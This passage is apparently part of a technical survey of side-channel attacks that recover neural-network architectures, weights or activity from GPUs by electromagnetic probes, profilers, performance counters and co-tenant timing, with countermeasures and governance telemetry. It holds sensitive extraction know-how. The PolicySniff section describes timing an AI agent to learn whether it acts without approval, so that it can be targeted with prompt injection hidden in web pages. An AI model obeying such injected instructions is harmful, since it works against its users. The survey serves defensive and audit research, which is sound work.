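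From 100 cm away, the correct values ranked 0, 4 and 11. An attacker picking the top-ranked value would have been right for one weight and wrong for the other two. The ranks are still strong evidence of a real signal, because a random ordering would put a given weight's correct value at rank 11 or better only about 0.2% of the time. However, Horvath and colleagues present these weights as examples and don't give a success rate over many weights.

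Measured against the three claims, this experiment demonstrates detection and a partial, heavily assisted recovery of single parameters. It doesn't recover a layer of the model, which has more than a billion parameters, and it assumes the architecture is known.

Without the seven known weights, the attacker would also have to guess the contribution of the other seven products, which raises the number of combinations for each weight from 5,106 to about 2⁴⁴ (18 trillion). Even then, the attacker would have to hold this contribution constant while changing the input to the target weight, which a user can't do just by choosing the words of a prompt. Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting the far-field leakage is "not yet practical".

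An attacker who wanted only the weights added by low-rank adaptation would still have to recover a large number of them. In Llama 3.2 1B, even a rank-8 adaptation of only the query matrices adds 16 × 8 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 524,288 weights across all 16 layers.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about extracting users' prompts and output tokens from language models on edge devices, rather than information about the models themselves.

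### From the next room

At longer distances, all the published results concern network architecture. Liang and colleagues recorded an RTX 2080 from two meters away, in the open and through a drywall partition 16 cm thick. They identified the layers of two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, by looking at the traces. Convolutions were recognizable by their arched shape and the gap after them, while short steps such as ReLU were hard to tell apart.

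They call this work preliminary and give no overall accuracy. They also knew which networks they were looking at, which makes the expected layers easier to find in a noisy trace.

The researchers estimated layer settings from the duration of the signal. For one input size, doubling the number of 3×3 filters from 64 to 128 almost doubled the duration. But the relationship did not follow a simple formula. For a smaller input, a layer whose filter moved two points at a time took more than twice as long as one whose filter moved one point at a time, although it needed only about a quarter of the multiplications, probably because the software had chosen a different method for it. An attacker therefore needs a table of durations measured on a similar GPU.

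In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) replaced reading the signal by eye with an automatic system called ModelSpy, and tested it on five consumer cards from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series. Their receiver fits in a backpack. The main obstacle was collecting enough labeled recordings, so they first trained ModelSpy on memory activity, which rises and falls with the radio signal and which they measured with a profiler on their own machines. They then adjusted the system using a smaller number of real recordings. The attacker needs a profiler only for this preparation.

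The paper's 141,000 inferences comprise 115,000 profiler traces, 13,000 radio recordings for training and 13,000 for testing. In tests on 260 architectures it had not seen before, the system labeled 97.6% of moments with the correct layer type and correctly identified 94.0% of layer settings, such as filter sizes.

Those figures are for a distance of one meter. The abstract gives them alongside a range of up to six meters, but accuracy was lower at that distance. The results below are for one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, except for the averages in the first and last rows.

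| Condition | Layer type correct | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m, average of five cards | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| 1 m | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| 5 m | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| 7 m | 42.3% | Not stated |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Wi-Fi router 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Prepared on PyTorch, victim on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Prepared on the other generation of cards | 70.5% | 67.7% |

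A software or hardware mismatch between the training and target systems reduced accuracy more than the wall or a distance of up to five meters did. Training on both frameworks brought accuracy on TensorFlow back to 95.0%, so an attacker who trains on a range of setups can avoid much of this loss.

As with the power cable, a high score per moment can hide errors in the sequence of layers. The reconstructed sequences needed an average of 0.14 corrections per layer. The average was 0.05 for variants of AlexNet, a simple chain of layers, and 0.20 for variants of ResNet-101, which is deep and has many shortcuts. For BERT, an early language model built from transformer blocks, it was 0.09. Xiao and colleagues also show signals from newer language models, but they don't measure how accurately ModelSpy reconstructs those models.

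The recovered architectures helped in altering images to fool the target networks. On one standard set of photographs, they raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points over a mixed group of substitute networks. However, an attacker who happened to pick the right public network could do as well. Images prepared on the public ResNet-34 fooled ResNet-101 56% of the time, the same rate as images prepared on ModelSpy's reconstruction.

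### What changes in a data center

All of these experiments used small edge boards or graphics cards for desktops and workstations. A limited search found no published test on data-center GPUs in a working rack, though one may exist. The available results suggest some of the problems such a test would have to handle.

The first difficulty is the number of GPUs. Maia and colleagues tested workstations with several cards and had no trouble isolating one when the power cables were more than 7 mm apart, but they give no accuracy figures for this test. Many AI servers don't have a separate cable for each GPU, because the GPUs plug into a shared board. At a distance, an antenna would receive overlapping signals from many GPUs.

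How much the GPUs' combined signals confuse an observer probably depends on how the operator divides the model. If each GPU runs different layers, the signals mix unrelated steps. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate them but leave this to future work. If all the GPUs work on parts of the same layer at once, their signals might rise and fall together. In either case, a neighboring server running another customer's model would add its own pattern.

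Large batches make a model's architecture easier to recover, at least when the GPU processes one batch at a time. Xiao and colleagues used batches of 64 to 784 images. Language-model servers, however, often add new requests to a batch while earlier ones are still running.

Large batches are less helpful for recovering weights. When Horvath and colleagues raised the batch size from 1 to 16 in *BarraCUDA*, the number of traces they needed rose modestly, from 300,000 to 500,000, but they knew every input in the batch. In a public service, most of the batch belongs to other users, so an attacker couldn't predict the sums those inputs produce. In *Kraken*, the signal from the language model was slightly weaker at a batch size of 128 than at 32, though a dependence on a single weight was still detectable from 25 cm.

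Larger chips are harder to probe. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker would have to find all the active multiprocessors on a data-center GPU and might need several probes to cover them. The Orin Nano has 8 multiprocessors, while an H100 module has 132.

Metal racks and server cases should weaken the signal, but they have openings for air and cables. Xiao and colleagues measured their distances from the outside of the victim's case, so not every computer case blocks the signal. The location of the memory may also matter. The consumer cards have separate memory chips connected by wires on the circuit board, while the H100 has its memory inside the processor's package, where the wires are shorter. Shorter wires generally radiate less, but this needs measuring.

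### Shielding, noise and other countermeasures

*BarraCUDA*, *Kraken* and *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* all suggest shielding, but none tested it. Horvath and colleagues expect a metal enclosure to solve the far-field problem. An enclosure would do little against a device owner, who can open it. When they reported *BarraCUDA* to NVIDIA, the company acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access.

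There is more evidence for noise as a defence, at least for hiding a model's architecture. Maia and colleagues ran increasing amounts of other work on the GPU during inference. Light background use made little difference, but once the extra work took up 45% to 50% of the GPU, fewer than half of the attack's labels were correct. Running that much extra work uses a lot of computing power and electricity. Maia and colleagues trained their classifier only on clean signals, so an attacker who trained on similarly noisy signals might do better.

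A radio jammer is another possible countermeasure. In the ModelSpy tests, a nearby Wi-Fi router acted as a weak jammer, but the attack still labeled 88.4% of moments correctly. Stronger interference across the same band would also disrupt the building's wireless network.

Random noise mainly lengthens an attack that recovers parameters. Averaging repeated traces reduces noise in proportion to the square root of their number, so noise twice as strong requires about four times as many traces. An owner with unlimited time can collect the extra traces, but someone with a hidden antenna may not be able to.

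Smaller inputs can blur the boundaries between layers. Maia and colleagues suggest processing one image at a time, which would leave their sensor with too little signal, though a better receiver might still work. Liang and colleagues could still distinguish the layers when an RTX 2080 processed one image of 96×96 pixels, but not when it processed three images of 28×28, which is too small for many applications.

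A developer can also add steps that do real work but don't affect the model's answer. Maia and colleagues' classifier identified these steps correctly but built the wrong network from them, because the signal doesn't show which results the model uses later. The extra steps slow the model, and the delay grows with their number and size.

Protecting the weights requires breaking the link between the signal and the weights' values. *CSI Neural Network* (2018), which describes an early attack on small processors, proposed two ways to do this that later papers repeat. The first is shuffling, in which the chip performs independent multiplications in a random order so that the attacker cannot tell which moment in the signal corresponds to which weight. According to *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), shuffling multiplies the number of measurements an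 attacker needs by p². If p is the number of positions an operation can take in the order, ten positions would raise the requirement from 100,000 measurements to 10 million.

The second is masking, in which the chip combines each sensitive value with a fresh random number and later removes the number's effect. The bits that flip then no longer depend on the weight alone. Designers have built masked neural-network chips. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) lists one that needed 5.9 times the chip area and added a 3.5% delay, and another that used 5.5 times the energy. Both are special-purpose designs, and a company that buys GPUs can't change the GPUs' circuits. Masking in software would be possible, but it would slow inference.

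*BarraCUDA* suggests a change with less overhead for 16-bit networks. The GPU normally starts each sum at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it started with the bias instead, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, with up to 2³² combinations instead of 2¹⁶. Horvath and colleagues didn't test this, and it wouldn't work for the 8-bit networks they attacked, because these store the bias in a different format from the running total.

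## Profilers and performance counters

A profiler lists kernels by name, with their durations, because developers need this information to make their programs faster. An attacker who can use one doesn't have to work out when each kernel starts and what it does from a noisy signal, as someone with an antenna does. Their success therefore depends mostly on whether they have permission to run the profiler and whose programs they may profile.

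### What the tools report

Anwar and colleagues used nvprof, a command-line profiler that NVIDIA has replaced with Nsight Systems in newer versions of CUDA. nvprof records a program's kernels, copies between host and GPU memory, and CUDA API calls made from the CPU. It also samples the GPU's clock speeds, temperature, power use and fan speed.

Performance counters give more detail about activity inside the chip. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's Volta generation can count 82 kinds of event, including executed instructions, cache misses, and reads and writes to GPU memory. Programs read the counters through CUPTI, NVIDIA's interface for profiling tools. Every multiprocessor has its own copy of some counters, so a single reading of executed instructions on a V100 GPU returns 80 numbers, one for each multiprocessor.

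In time-series mode, nvprof lists every kernel launch in order. In aggregate mode, it groups launches by kernel and reports the number of launches, their total time, and their average, shortest and longest durations.

An aggregate profile can still reveal a network's depth. When Anwar and colleagues ran RoBERTa ten times, one matrix-multiplication kernel ran 240 times and another 720 times, or 24 and 72 times per inference. The version they describe has about 355 million parameters, which corresponds to 24 blocks, so the counts fit one launch of the first kernel and three of the second in every block.

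The totals in an aggregate profile don't show how the layers are arranged. A network that alternates two kinds of layer could have the same totals as one that runs all the layers of one kind first. Aggregate profiles are better for recognizing a known network than for reconstructing an unfamiliar one. Reconstruction requires an ordered trace like those in DeepSniffer. Anwar and colleagues chose aggregate profiles because they vary less between runs. Scheduling, heat and other programs can change the order and timing of individual kernels, and averaging removes some of this variation.

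### Spying through one's own counters

In 2018, ordinary users could read the performance counters on NVIDIA GPUs. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that this let one program spy on another. The spying program could see only the events of its own kernels, but the other program's activity affected those events. If the two programs share a cache, for example, the other program's data can push out the spying program's data. The spying program then has to fetch its data again, and its own counters record the extra cache misses.

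The victim in the neural-network experiment was a program from the Rodinia GPU benchmarks that trains a small network. The spy ran on the same GPU with ordinary user permissions. It launched a long series of short kernels that used the caches, memory and arithmetic units, and read the counters after each one.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues varied the victim's input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size. They trained a classifier to identify the size from the spy's counters, and it reached an average precision (the share of its answers that are right) of 88.6%. They don't state how many sizes they used, but if each was double the last, there were 11, and a random guess would be right about 9% of the time.

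The paper's abstract describes this as deriving "the internal parameters of a neural network model", which overstates the result. The attack recovered the width of the input layer, but no weights or other details of the architecture, and the attacker already knew which program the victim was running. Another experiment in the paper had a stronger result. A spy used the counters to identify which of 200 websites a browser was displaying, with 93% precision.

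Naghibijouybari and colleagues suggested making the counter readings less frequent or coarser, which would still let developers use them. They tested this on the amount of free GPU memory, which any program could query, rather than on the counters. Rounding the amount to 4 MB steps and limiting the number of queries reduced the precision of website identification to about 4%. They expected similar limits to work for the counters.

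### The restriction

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, which gave administrators control over the counters instead of making them less precise. The flaw is listed as CVE-2018-6260 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* (November 2018) describes a side channel in the counters that may expose application data. According to the entry, an attacker needs local access to the machine and can't exploit the flaw over a network.

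Drivers starting with version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows restrict the counters to administrators, according to NVIDIA's current support page. An administrator can lift the restriction for everyone. Since driver series R610, Linux administrators can also grant access to individual users or groups, with separate permissions for a user's own programs, for the whole GPU and for hardware tracing. The older setting overrides these permissions, so counters that were opened to everyone stay open.

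*Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) recovered much more of a network's architecture than *Rendered Insecure* had two years earlier. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attacker who can run programs on the same GPU as the victim but has no access to the victim's model or code. The GPU switches between the attacker's and the victim's programs, and each switch causes delays that depend partly on what the victim was doing.

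The attacker launches several small kernels to slow the victim down, which gives more time to take measurements during each layer. Neural networks trained on such measurements then identify the layer types and estimate settings such as the number and size of filters. The attacker corrects unlikely layer sequences using common design rules, such as that pooling usually follows convolution. The attack reconstructed well-known image networks, including ZFNet and VGG16, with high accuracy.

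The *Leaky DNN* attack needs more access than its cloud setting suggests. The attacker reads performance counters through CUPTI, which current drivers no longer allow ordinary users to do. Anwar and colleagues point out that the attacker also has to watch the victim train its model. A company that trains on its own machines and rents a cloud GPU only for inference would not be exposed to this attack.

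### InferNet

The first version of InferNet, *EZClone* (2023), identified 36 image networks with 100% accuracy using as few as three kernel measurements. For the 2026 version, Anwar and colleagues collected 90 networks, 60 in PyTorch and 30 in TensorFlow. Of these designs, 24 appear in both frameworks, so the collection has about 66 distinct designs.

They profiled each network on two GPUs, a Tesla T4 in Google's Colab cloud service and a Quadro RTX 8000 in their own server. They made 20 aggregate profiles per network on each GPU, or 3,600 in all. Each profile covered ten inferences, each on a single all-zero input. They then trained seven kinds of classifier to identify the network from its profile.

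The table compares the random forest, their best classifier under matching conditions, with whichever classifier did best in each test.

| Test | Random forest | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Complete profile, same GPU and framework | 100% | 100% |
| CPU calls to CUDA only | 100% | 100% |
| Clock speeds, temperature, power and similar readings only | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Presence or absence of each kernel or event only | 52.4% | 57.4% |
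| Half of the weights removed | 100% | 100% |
| Prepared on the RTX 8000, victim on the T4 | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| Prepared on the T4, victim on the RTX 8000 | 45.3% | 74.6% |
| Prepared on PyTorch, victim on TensorFlow | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Prepared on TensorFlow, victim on PyTorch | 41.1% | 64.1% |

The 100% in the first row covers the 60 PyTorch networks rather than all 90. This is still a strong result, since a random guess among 60 would be right 1.7% of the time. Only four of the 60 are language models, all versions of RoBERTa and XLM-R, which are designed to analyze text rather than write it. The collection's text generators, such as GPT-2 and Gemma, are among the TensorFlow models.

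The task was also easier because the training and test profiles came from the same networks on the same GPU, and repeated profiles of a network were often nearly identical. Most of the classifiers needed only one training profile per network. This lets an attacker add a new candidate network in a minute or two, but it also means that the attack mostly looks up a known fingerprint.

Anwar and colleagues also tested altered networks. Replacing a final layer for 1,000 categories with one for 10 didn't reduce the random forest's accuracy, even when the classifier used only three kernel measurements. Removing half of the weights didn't reduce it either, but they did this by setting individual weights to zero, which normally leaves the matrices the same size, so the GPU runs the same kernels. Removing whole filters or layers would probably change the profile more.

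The reported 75% accuracy across GPUs is rounded from 74.6% in the table and comes from a simple classifier called naive Bayes. The random forest identified fewer than half of the networks correctly in the same tests. Both GPUs belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation, so the tests don't cover an attacker who prepares on a much older or newer chip. When only the network's family mattered, such as ResNet or VGG, naive Bayes was right about 96% of the time. This could be enough for an attacker who wants a similar network for preparing adversarial images.

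An attacker can avoid the drop in accuracy between frameworks by training on profiles from both. PyTorch and TensorFlow use largely different kernels for the same network, but a random forest trained this way was right every time. The attacker can also train on profiles from several GPUs, or rent the victim's model of GPU if they know what it is.

Anwar and colleagues didn't vary the batch size or input length. Both matter on a busy language-model server, where the software may choose different kernels for different requests. An attacker who can run the model privately can avoid this problem by choosing the inputs, but someone observing a public service can't.

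### Power readings from software

The third row of the table shows how much an attacker could learn from software readings of the GPU's general condition, without kernel names. In Anwar and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa drew an average of 34.5 watts and heated the GPU to about 62°C, compared with 27.9 watts and about 52°C for GoogLeNet.

The random forest identified 61.3% of the networks from such readings, far more than chance. But it scored 100% on its training profiles, which suggests that it partly overfit to the conditions of particular runs. A GPU already warm from earlier work might cause it to misidentify networks. *Energon* (2025) studies power and temperature as side channels for transformers.

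Unlike a kernel list, power and temperature readings describe the whole GPU, including other users' work. The restriction on performance counters doesn't cover these readings, and NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, normally shows them to ordinary users. A user who can't profile another user's program may still see how much power the GPU draws while that program runs. A small kernel takes microseconds and the readings update more slowly than that, so they are better for recognizing a workload than for separating its layers.

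### Whose program the attacker can profile

Anwar and colleagues present InferNet as a threat to models in the cloud. Their attacker has an executable file that contains the model, starts it on a GPU and profiles it without root access. A customer's employee with a copy of licensed software is in this position, but a user who sends requests to a hosted model is not, because the provider's server starts the program and the user can't attach a profiler to it.

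The attacker needs the executable to profile the model. Anwar and colleagues note that tools for analyzing compiled programs can also recover a model, but that these take more skill and require access to the file's contents. A profile would be useful if the developer had encrypted or disguised the file, since the model still has to run its kernels.

The driver restriction has a different effect depending on who started the program and who controls the machine.

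| Case | What a profiler could show | Does the restriction stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A user profiles a program they started | Kernels, timings, CUDA calls and counters | Only the counters |
| A user spies on another user's program | Its effects on the spy's own counters | Yes |
| A user brings old tools in a container | The same as in the first two cases | The counters, if the host has a current driver |
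| An administrator profiles a customer's job | Kernels, timings, CUDA calls and counters | No |

**One's own program.** NVIDIA's restriction applies to performance counters and to the GPU's hardware event system. InferNet mostly uses kernel times and the number of launches, which a profiler can record without counters, though some profiler versions may not run without permission. The strongest evidence that the restriction doesn't prevent this attack is in the second row of InferNet's results, where the random forest identified every network from the program's CUDA calls alone. Those calls happen on the CPU, where the person who starts the program can time them. Attackers using their own machine are also its administrators and can turn the counters back on.

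*Rendered Insecure* describes a spy that uses performance counters to observe another user's program. Restricting the counters to administrators stops this attack unless the spy is an administrator. Almusaddar and colleagues explain that CUPTI can profile only kernels in the profiler's own context, the GPU workspace that belongs to a program. The spy therefore can't list the victim's kernels and has to rely on changes in its own counters. Without permission to read those counters, it can still time its own kernels, but it loses the detail about which part of the chip is busy.

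A customer with administrator rights inside a virtual machine is harder to classify. They can change the driver there, as the attacker in *NeurObfuscator* does by installing an older one. If the virtual machine has the whole GPU, there is no other customer on it to spy on. If several customers share the GPU, whether one can spy on the others depends on what the host lets each virtual machine read.

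**Old tools in a container.** A container packages a program with the software it needs, which can include an old version of CUDA. NVIDIA ties its restriction on profiling access to the driver, which a container normally shares with the host. NVIDIA also states that profiling inside a container requires an administrator either to enable access on the host or to start the container with extra permissions. Anwar and colleagues instead describe the restriction as a feature of later nvprof versions, and argue that older tools in a container may keep working after newer ones have restricted access.

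On a host with a current driver, an old profiler should therefore be no better at reading counters than a new one. It would help only where the driver predates the restriction or an administrator has opened the counters to all users. The Colab experiment doesn't settle the matter, because Anwar and colleagues profiled their own programs there rather than another customer's.

NVIDIA's driver always lets administrators profile, so restricting other users' access does not protect a cloud customer from the cloud operator's staff. An administrator must still get the profiler into the same context as the customer's program, which is easy if the operator's software starts the job and harder if the job runs inside the customer's own virtual machine. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode disables the performance counters to prevent this.

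### Cloud settings and AMD

How much of this matters in practice depends on the settings cloud providers choose, and there is little published evidence about those settings. Anwar and colleagues write that some providers let ordinary users profile by default, but that their attack isn't possible on every platform. Almusaddar and colleagues write that operators often disable software access to the counters because of the leak. Both can be true, since providers use different drivers and settings, but neither paper includes a survey of providers. NVIDIA's page lists the permissions an administrator can grant but has no information on which ones cloud companies grant.

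A customer who rents a whole GPU has good reason to want access to its counters, because large models are difficult to tune without them. Granting this access exposes little, since the customer can only observe their own work. Access is risky when customers share a GPU and all of them can read its counters. A provider that offers both kinds of rental needs different settings for each.

AMD's position is less clear. Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that AMD's software let programs query free GPU memory, as NVIDIA's did, and that AMD supported performance counters on Linux and Windows. They sent AMD and Intel a draft of their paper so that the companies could check their own GPUs. AMD still offers developers its counters through the GPU Performance API.

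A limited search found no public statement from AMD about this attack, and no AMD counterpart to CVE-2018-6260. *Rendered Insecure* and *InferNet* report experiments only on NVIDIA hardware. The same principle should apply to AMD GPUs, because programs running on them also compete for caches and memory. But AMD's counters and scheduling are different, so the NVIDIA results don't show how much a user could learn on an AMD GPU.

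### The cost of switching counters off

A GPU's owner, like an attacker, may want to know what the GPU is running. *ShadowScope*, by Almusaddar and colleagues, uses performance counters to check whether someone has tampered with a program's kernels. Nael Abu-Ghazaleh co-authored both this paper and *Rendered Insecure*.

To use ShadowScope, the owner first runs the trusted program and records its counters as a reference. ShadowScope inserts a small marker kernel before and after each kernel it checks. The markers use an operation that is rare in ordinary kernels, so they appear as spikes in the trace and divide it into segments. In AlexNet, each segment corresponds to one layer. ShadowScope compares every new run with the reference and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

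Almusaddar and colleagues tested this on a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060 against four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a kernel to malicious code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Flipping bits in memory by repeated access | About 100% | 4% |
| Blocking memory to slow down other programs | 100% | 4% |

Some short kernels had poor results that the averages don't show. In one sorting program, 25% of normal runs set off an alarm because CUPTI took fewer than 20 readings per kernel. Other programs on the GPU also disturbed the traces. Even a 2% false alarm rate would be a nuisance on a server that runs thousands of jobs a day, unless the operator could check each alarm quickly.

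ShadowScope needs the counter access that NVIDIA's driver restriction took away from ordinary users. Almusaddar and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and propose hardware that would compare the counters with the reference inside the GPU, without exposing the readings to software. They estimate that it would slow programs by 4.6% on average. The hardware would require a new chip design, so owners of existing GPUs can't add it, but they can use the newer driver permissions to give counter access only to a monitoring account.

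That solution assumes that the owner is honest. A regulator or other outside auditor may want to check whether the owner is secretly training a model, but an owner with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the counters. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for measurements that don't rely on the counters.

In one approach, the auditor sends the GPU a task and times the reply. The task can be a puzzle that the GPU can solve only by trying many inputs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a solution takes 1/p attempts on average. When p is one in 10 million, a GPU that makes a million attempts per second needs about 10 seconds on average. If it averages 20 seconds, it may be spending half its capacity on something else.

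A single reply is almost useless because solving times depend on luck, and their typical variation is as large as their average. The auditor therefore has to send many puzzles. The average over 100 puzzles is usually within about 10% of its true value, and the auditor can compare it with a limit set in advance.

Other tasks test different parts of the GPU. Large matrix multiplications occupy the Tensor Cores, and the auditor can check the answers without repeating all the work. The owner cannot speed up a long chain of calculations by dividing it among many processors, because each step needs the result of the last. A memory test uses read times to check whether data is in GPU memory, since reading it from elsewhere takes longer.

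These tasks take electricity and GPU time away from useful work. Monfared and colleagues also describe the results as indications of activity, not proof. For an auditor who can't trust the counters, the results can suggest that a GPU is busy but can't identify the model it is running. Anwar and colleagues identified the model in under a minute with a profiler.

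## What a co-tenant sees without special permission

A customer who shares a GPU with strangers normally can't open the machine, and NVIDIA's current driver doesn't let ordinary users read the performance counters. But customers can still time their own programs. Two programs that need the same part of a machine delay each other, which is called contention, and the length of the delay depends on what the other program is doing. An attacker can run a small test program repeatedly and infer a neighbor's activity from changes in how long the test takes.

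Programs that run at the same time compete for memory, processing units or a link. Programs that take turns make each other wait, and one can push the other's data out of a cache between turns. In either case, the attacker learns only from delays in their own program, without ever reading the neighbor's data.

### Timing instead of counters

In the attack through GPU counters by Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2018), the spy and the victim ran on the same operating system. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*, put them in separate virtual machines that shared an Intel HD530, a small GPU built into a desktop processor. The virtualization software blocked both machines from reading the GPU's counters, so the attacker instead timed a short program that read a number from memory, squared it and wrote it back. The more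 heavily the other machine used the GPU, the longer the program took.

A classifier trained on these times could tell whether the other machine was idle, playing a 4K video or running a game, with an F1 score of 0.95. (A high F1 score means the classifier gives few wrong answers and misses few cases.) It also identified with 100% accuracy which of five image networks was running, compared with 20% for guessing.

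Liu and colleagues had only two virtual machines on the GPU, and they trained and tested their classifiers on recordings of the same five networks. Results also varied by classifier. Two of the four they tried on the networks made no mistakes, but the worst had an F1 score of only 0.50. A single running time gives much less detail than a set of counters, and a year later *Leaky DNN* still relied on counters to recover individual layers.

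### Taking turns on one GPU

By default, NVIDIA GPUs run different users' programs in turns, giving each program sole use of the processing units for a short period called a time slice. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that a slice lasts at most about 2 milliseconds and ends sooner if the program runs out of work. Their attacker runs an empty loop that is slightly too long for one slice, so it pauses while the victim takes a turn. The pause lengthens the loop's running time by the length of the victim's turn plus some overhead. When the victim's turns lasted 0.5 milliseconds, the loop took about 0.7 milliseconds longer than it did alone.

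Kim and colleagues used these delays to identify which of 20 image networks the victim was training. On three consumer cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090, the average F1 score was 94.4%, while a random guess would be right 5% of the time. The score barely changed when the victim trained on images that the attacker hadn't used in preparation. In a second test, the attacker tried to identify which of 200 websites a browser was displaying and succeeded about 92% of the time.

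Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. With one to three background programs running, the average F1 score was 86% if the attacker had prepared with the same number, and 68% if the number had changed. In the worst case it was 50%.

The attack also depends on how the GPU is shared. Kim and colleagues saw no time-slicing between two CUDA programs when they turned on Multi-Process Service, which lets such programs run side by side. An attacker would then have no turns to measure while a neighbor trains a network. Graphics programs still take turns with CUDA programs in this mode, so it didn't protect the browser.

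*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same timing tool to spy on an AI agent running on an A100. The agent had instructions either to ask for approval before consequential actions, such as deleting files, or to go ahead without asking. An attacker who knew which agents act without approval could target them with malicious instructions hidden in a web page, although Fu and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

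The agent used the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The instruction affected which of the model's specialized sub-networks processed a task, even when the task's wording was identical. It also changed the running time, because the software ran each selected sub-network separately. In one set of tests, the agent processed requests about 83 milliseconds faster on average under the cautious instruction.

The attacker had to know both possible instructions and the exact task, and to time both versions on the same GPU beforehand. The attack then identified the instruction 94.2% of the time for actions nobody had approved, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 88.8% of the time on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both instructions, so the attacker could learn something the decision didn't reveal.

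A victim would probably notice this attack. The agent's median processing time rose from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds because the attacker's loop takes turns on the GPU even though it calculates nothing. Measuring less often reduced this to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%. Kim and colleagues describe their loop as lightweight, which is true of its memory and cache use but not its GPU time.

The result may not hold for faster serving software. Fu and colleagues profiled vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and found that it combined the sub-networks' work and launched the same 216 kernels for every output token. However, they profiled only the decode phase, whereas their attack targeted prefill.

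*SparLeak* (2026) describes an attack that aims to infer the content of prompts and answers from models with sparse attention. These models read only selected entries of the key-value cache, so the pattern of memory reads depends on what the user wrote. A program on the same undivided GPU looks for the effects of these reads. The attack assumes that the server uses the same memory for prompts from one request to the next, which keeps the attacker's preparation valid.

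### Virtual machines and partitions

Cloud customers who share a GPU usually have separate virtual machines. With NVIDIA's vGPU software, each machine gets its own portion of GPU memory. The machines take turns on the processing units, so an attacker has to look for traces that remain after the victim's turn.

In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) used the GPU's translation caches (TLBs), which store recent translations from virtual to physical memory addresses. Their attacker fills these caches with its own entries, waits for the victim to take a turn on the GPU, and then uses timing to find which entries the victim pushed out. An ordinary data cache would be less useful because a graphics program can overwrite all of it in one turn. The attack was easier because programs under vGPU used the same addresses every time they ran.

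On an A10, a data-center GPU that clouds commonly divide among customers, the attack identified with up to 91% accuracy which websites a virtual-desktop user was visiting. It also revealed hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2. Jin and colleagues didn't test it on a neural network. NVIDIA concluded that the leak wasn't a bug, but said its newer GPUs would isolate these caches better.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) should separate customers more thoroughly, because it divides the chip itself into partitions. Kim and colleagues recommend it as a defense against their attack, and the spy program in *PolicySniff* detected nothing from a neighboring partition, but MIG does not block every timing signal.

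*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a timing channel that crosses partitions on an H100. When a program launches a kernel, the GPU issues a memory barrier, an operation that keeps memory accesses in the right order. The barrier delays a certain kind of memory read in the other partitions. A neighbor can time its own reads of this kind to detect the victim's kernel launches without a profiler. Language models differ in their launch patterns, which let Gu, Levine and colleagues identify which model was running and estimate its input and output token counts.

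*PAGE404* (2026) reports another leak between partitions, this one from the hardware that controls when pages move between CPU and GPU memory. The attack distinguished 10 GPU programs with 94% accuracy, but only when they used memory that the operating system had allocated. It relies on delays in the attacker's own work, whereas the *UMProbe* experiments relied on counters.

Fu and colleagues mention a related attack called GhostAccess, which identifies the architecture and size of another customer's model through the CPU's cache when the model uses unified memory.

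### Links between GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs that exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways to observe this traffic from another GPU on the same link. The attacker either sends small transfers over the link and times them, or reads NVLink's performance counters, some of which also count other users' traffic.

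They tested both on 18 programs, 10 that trained neural networks and 8 that simulated molecules. The machines were an NVIDIA DGX-1 with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud server with V100s. The table gives the best classifier's F1 score in each test. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

| Machine and GPUs used by the victim | Timing only | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|
| DGX-1, 2 GPUs | 82.7% | 92.2% |
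| DGX-1, 4 GPUs | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| DGX-1, 8 GPUs | 82.3% | 90.9% |
| Google Cloud, 2 GPUs | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Google Cloud, 4 GPUs | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Google Cloud, 8 GPUs | 73.4% | 85.4% |

Timing, which an ordinary user can measure, was therefore enough on its own for most of the result. But in these tests the attacker and victim were on the same system or in the same virtual machine, as they might be on a university server. In a cloud, they would normally have separate virtual machines.

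The attack between virtual machines depends on the counters because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, isolation between the machines prevents the attacker from causing contention on the victim's link. The attacker regains access to the counters by installing an older driver in its own machine, which requires administrator rights there. The attack identified which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6%. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to identify neural networks this way.

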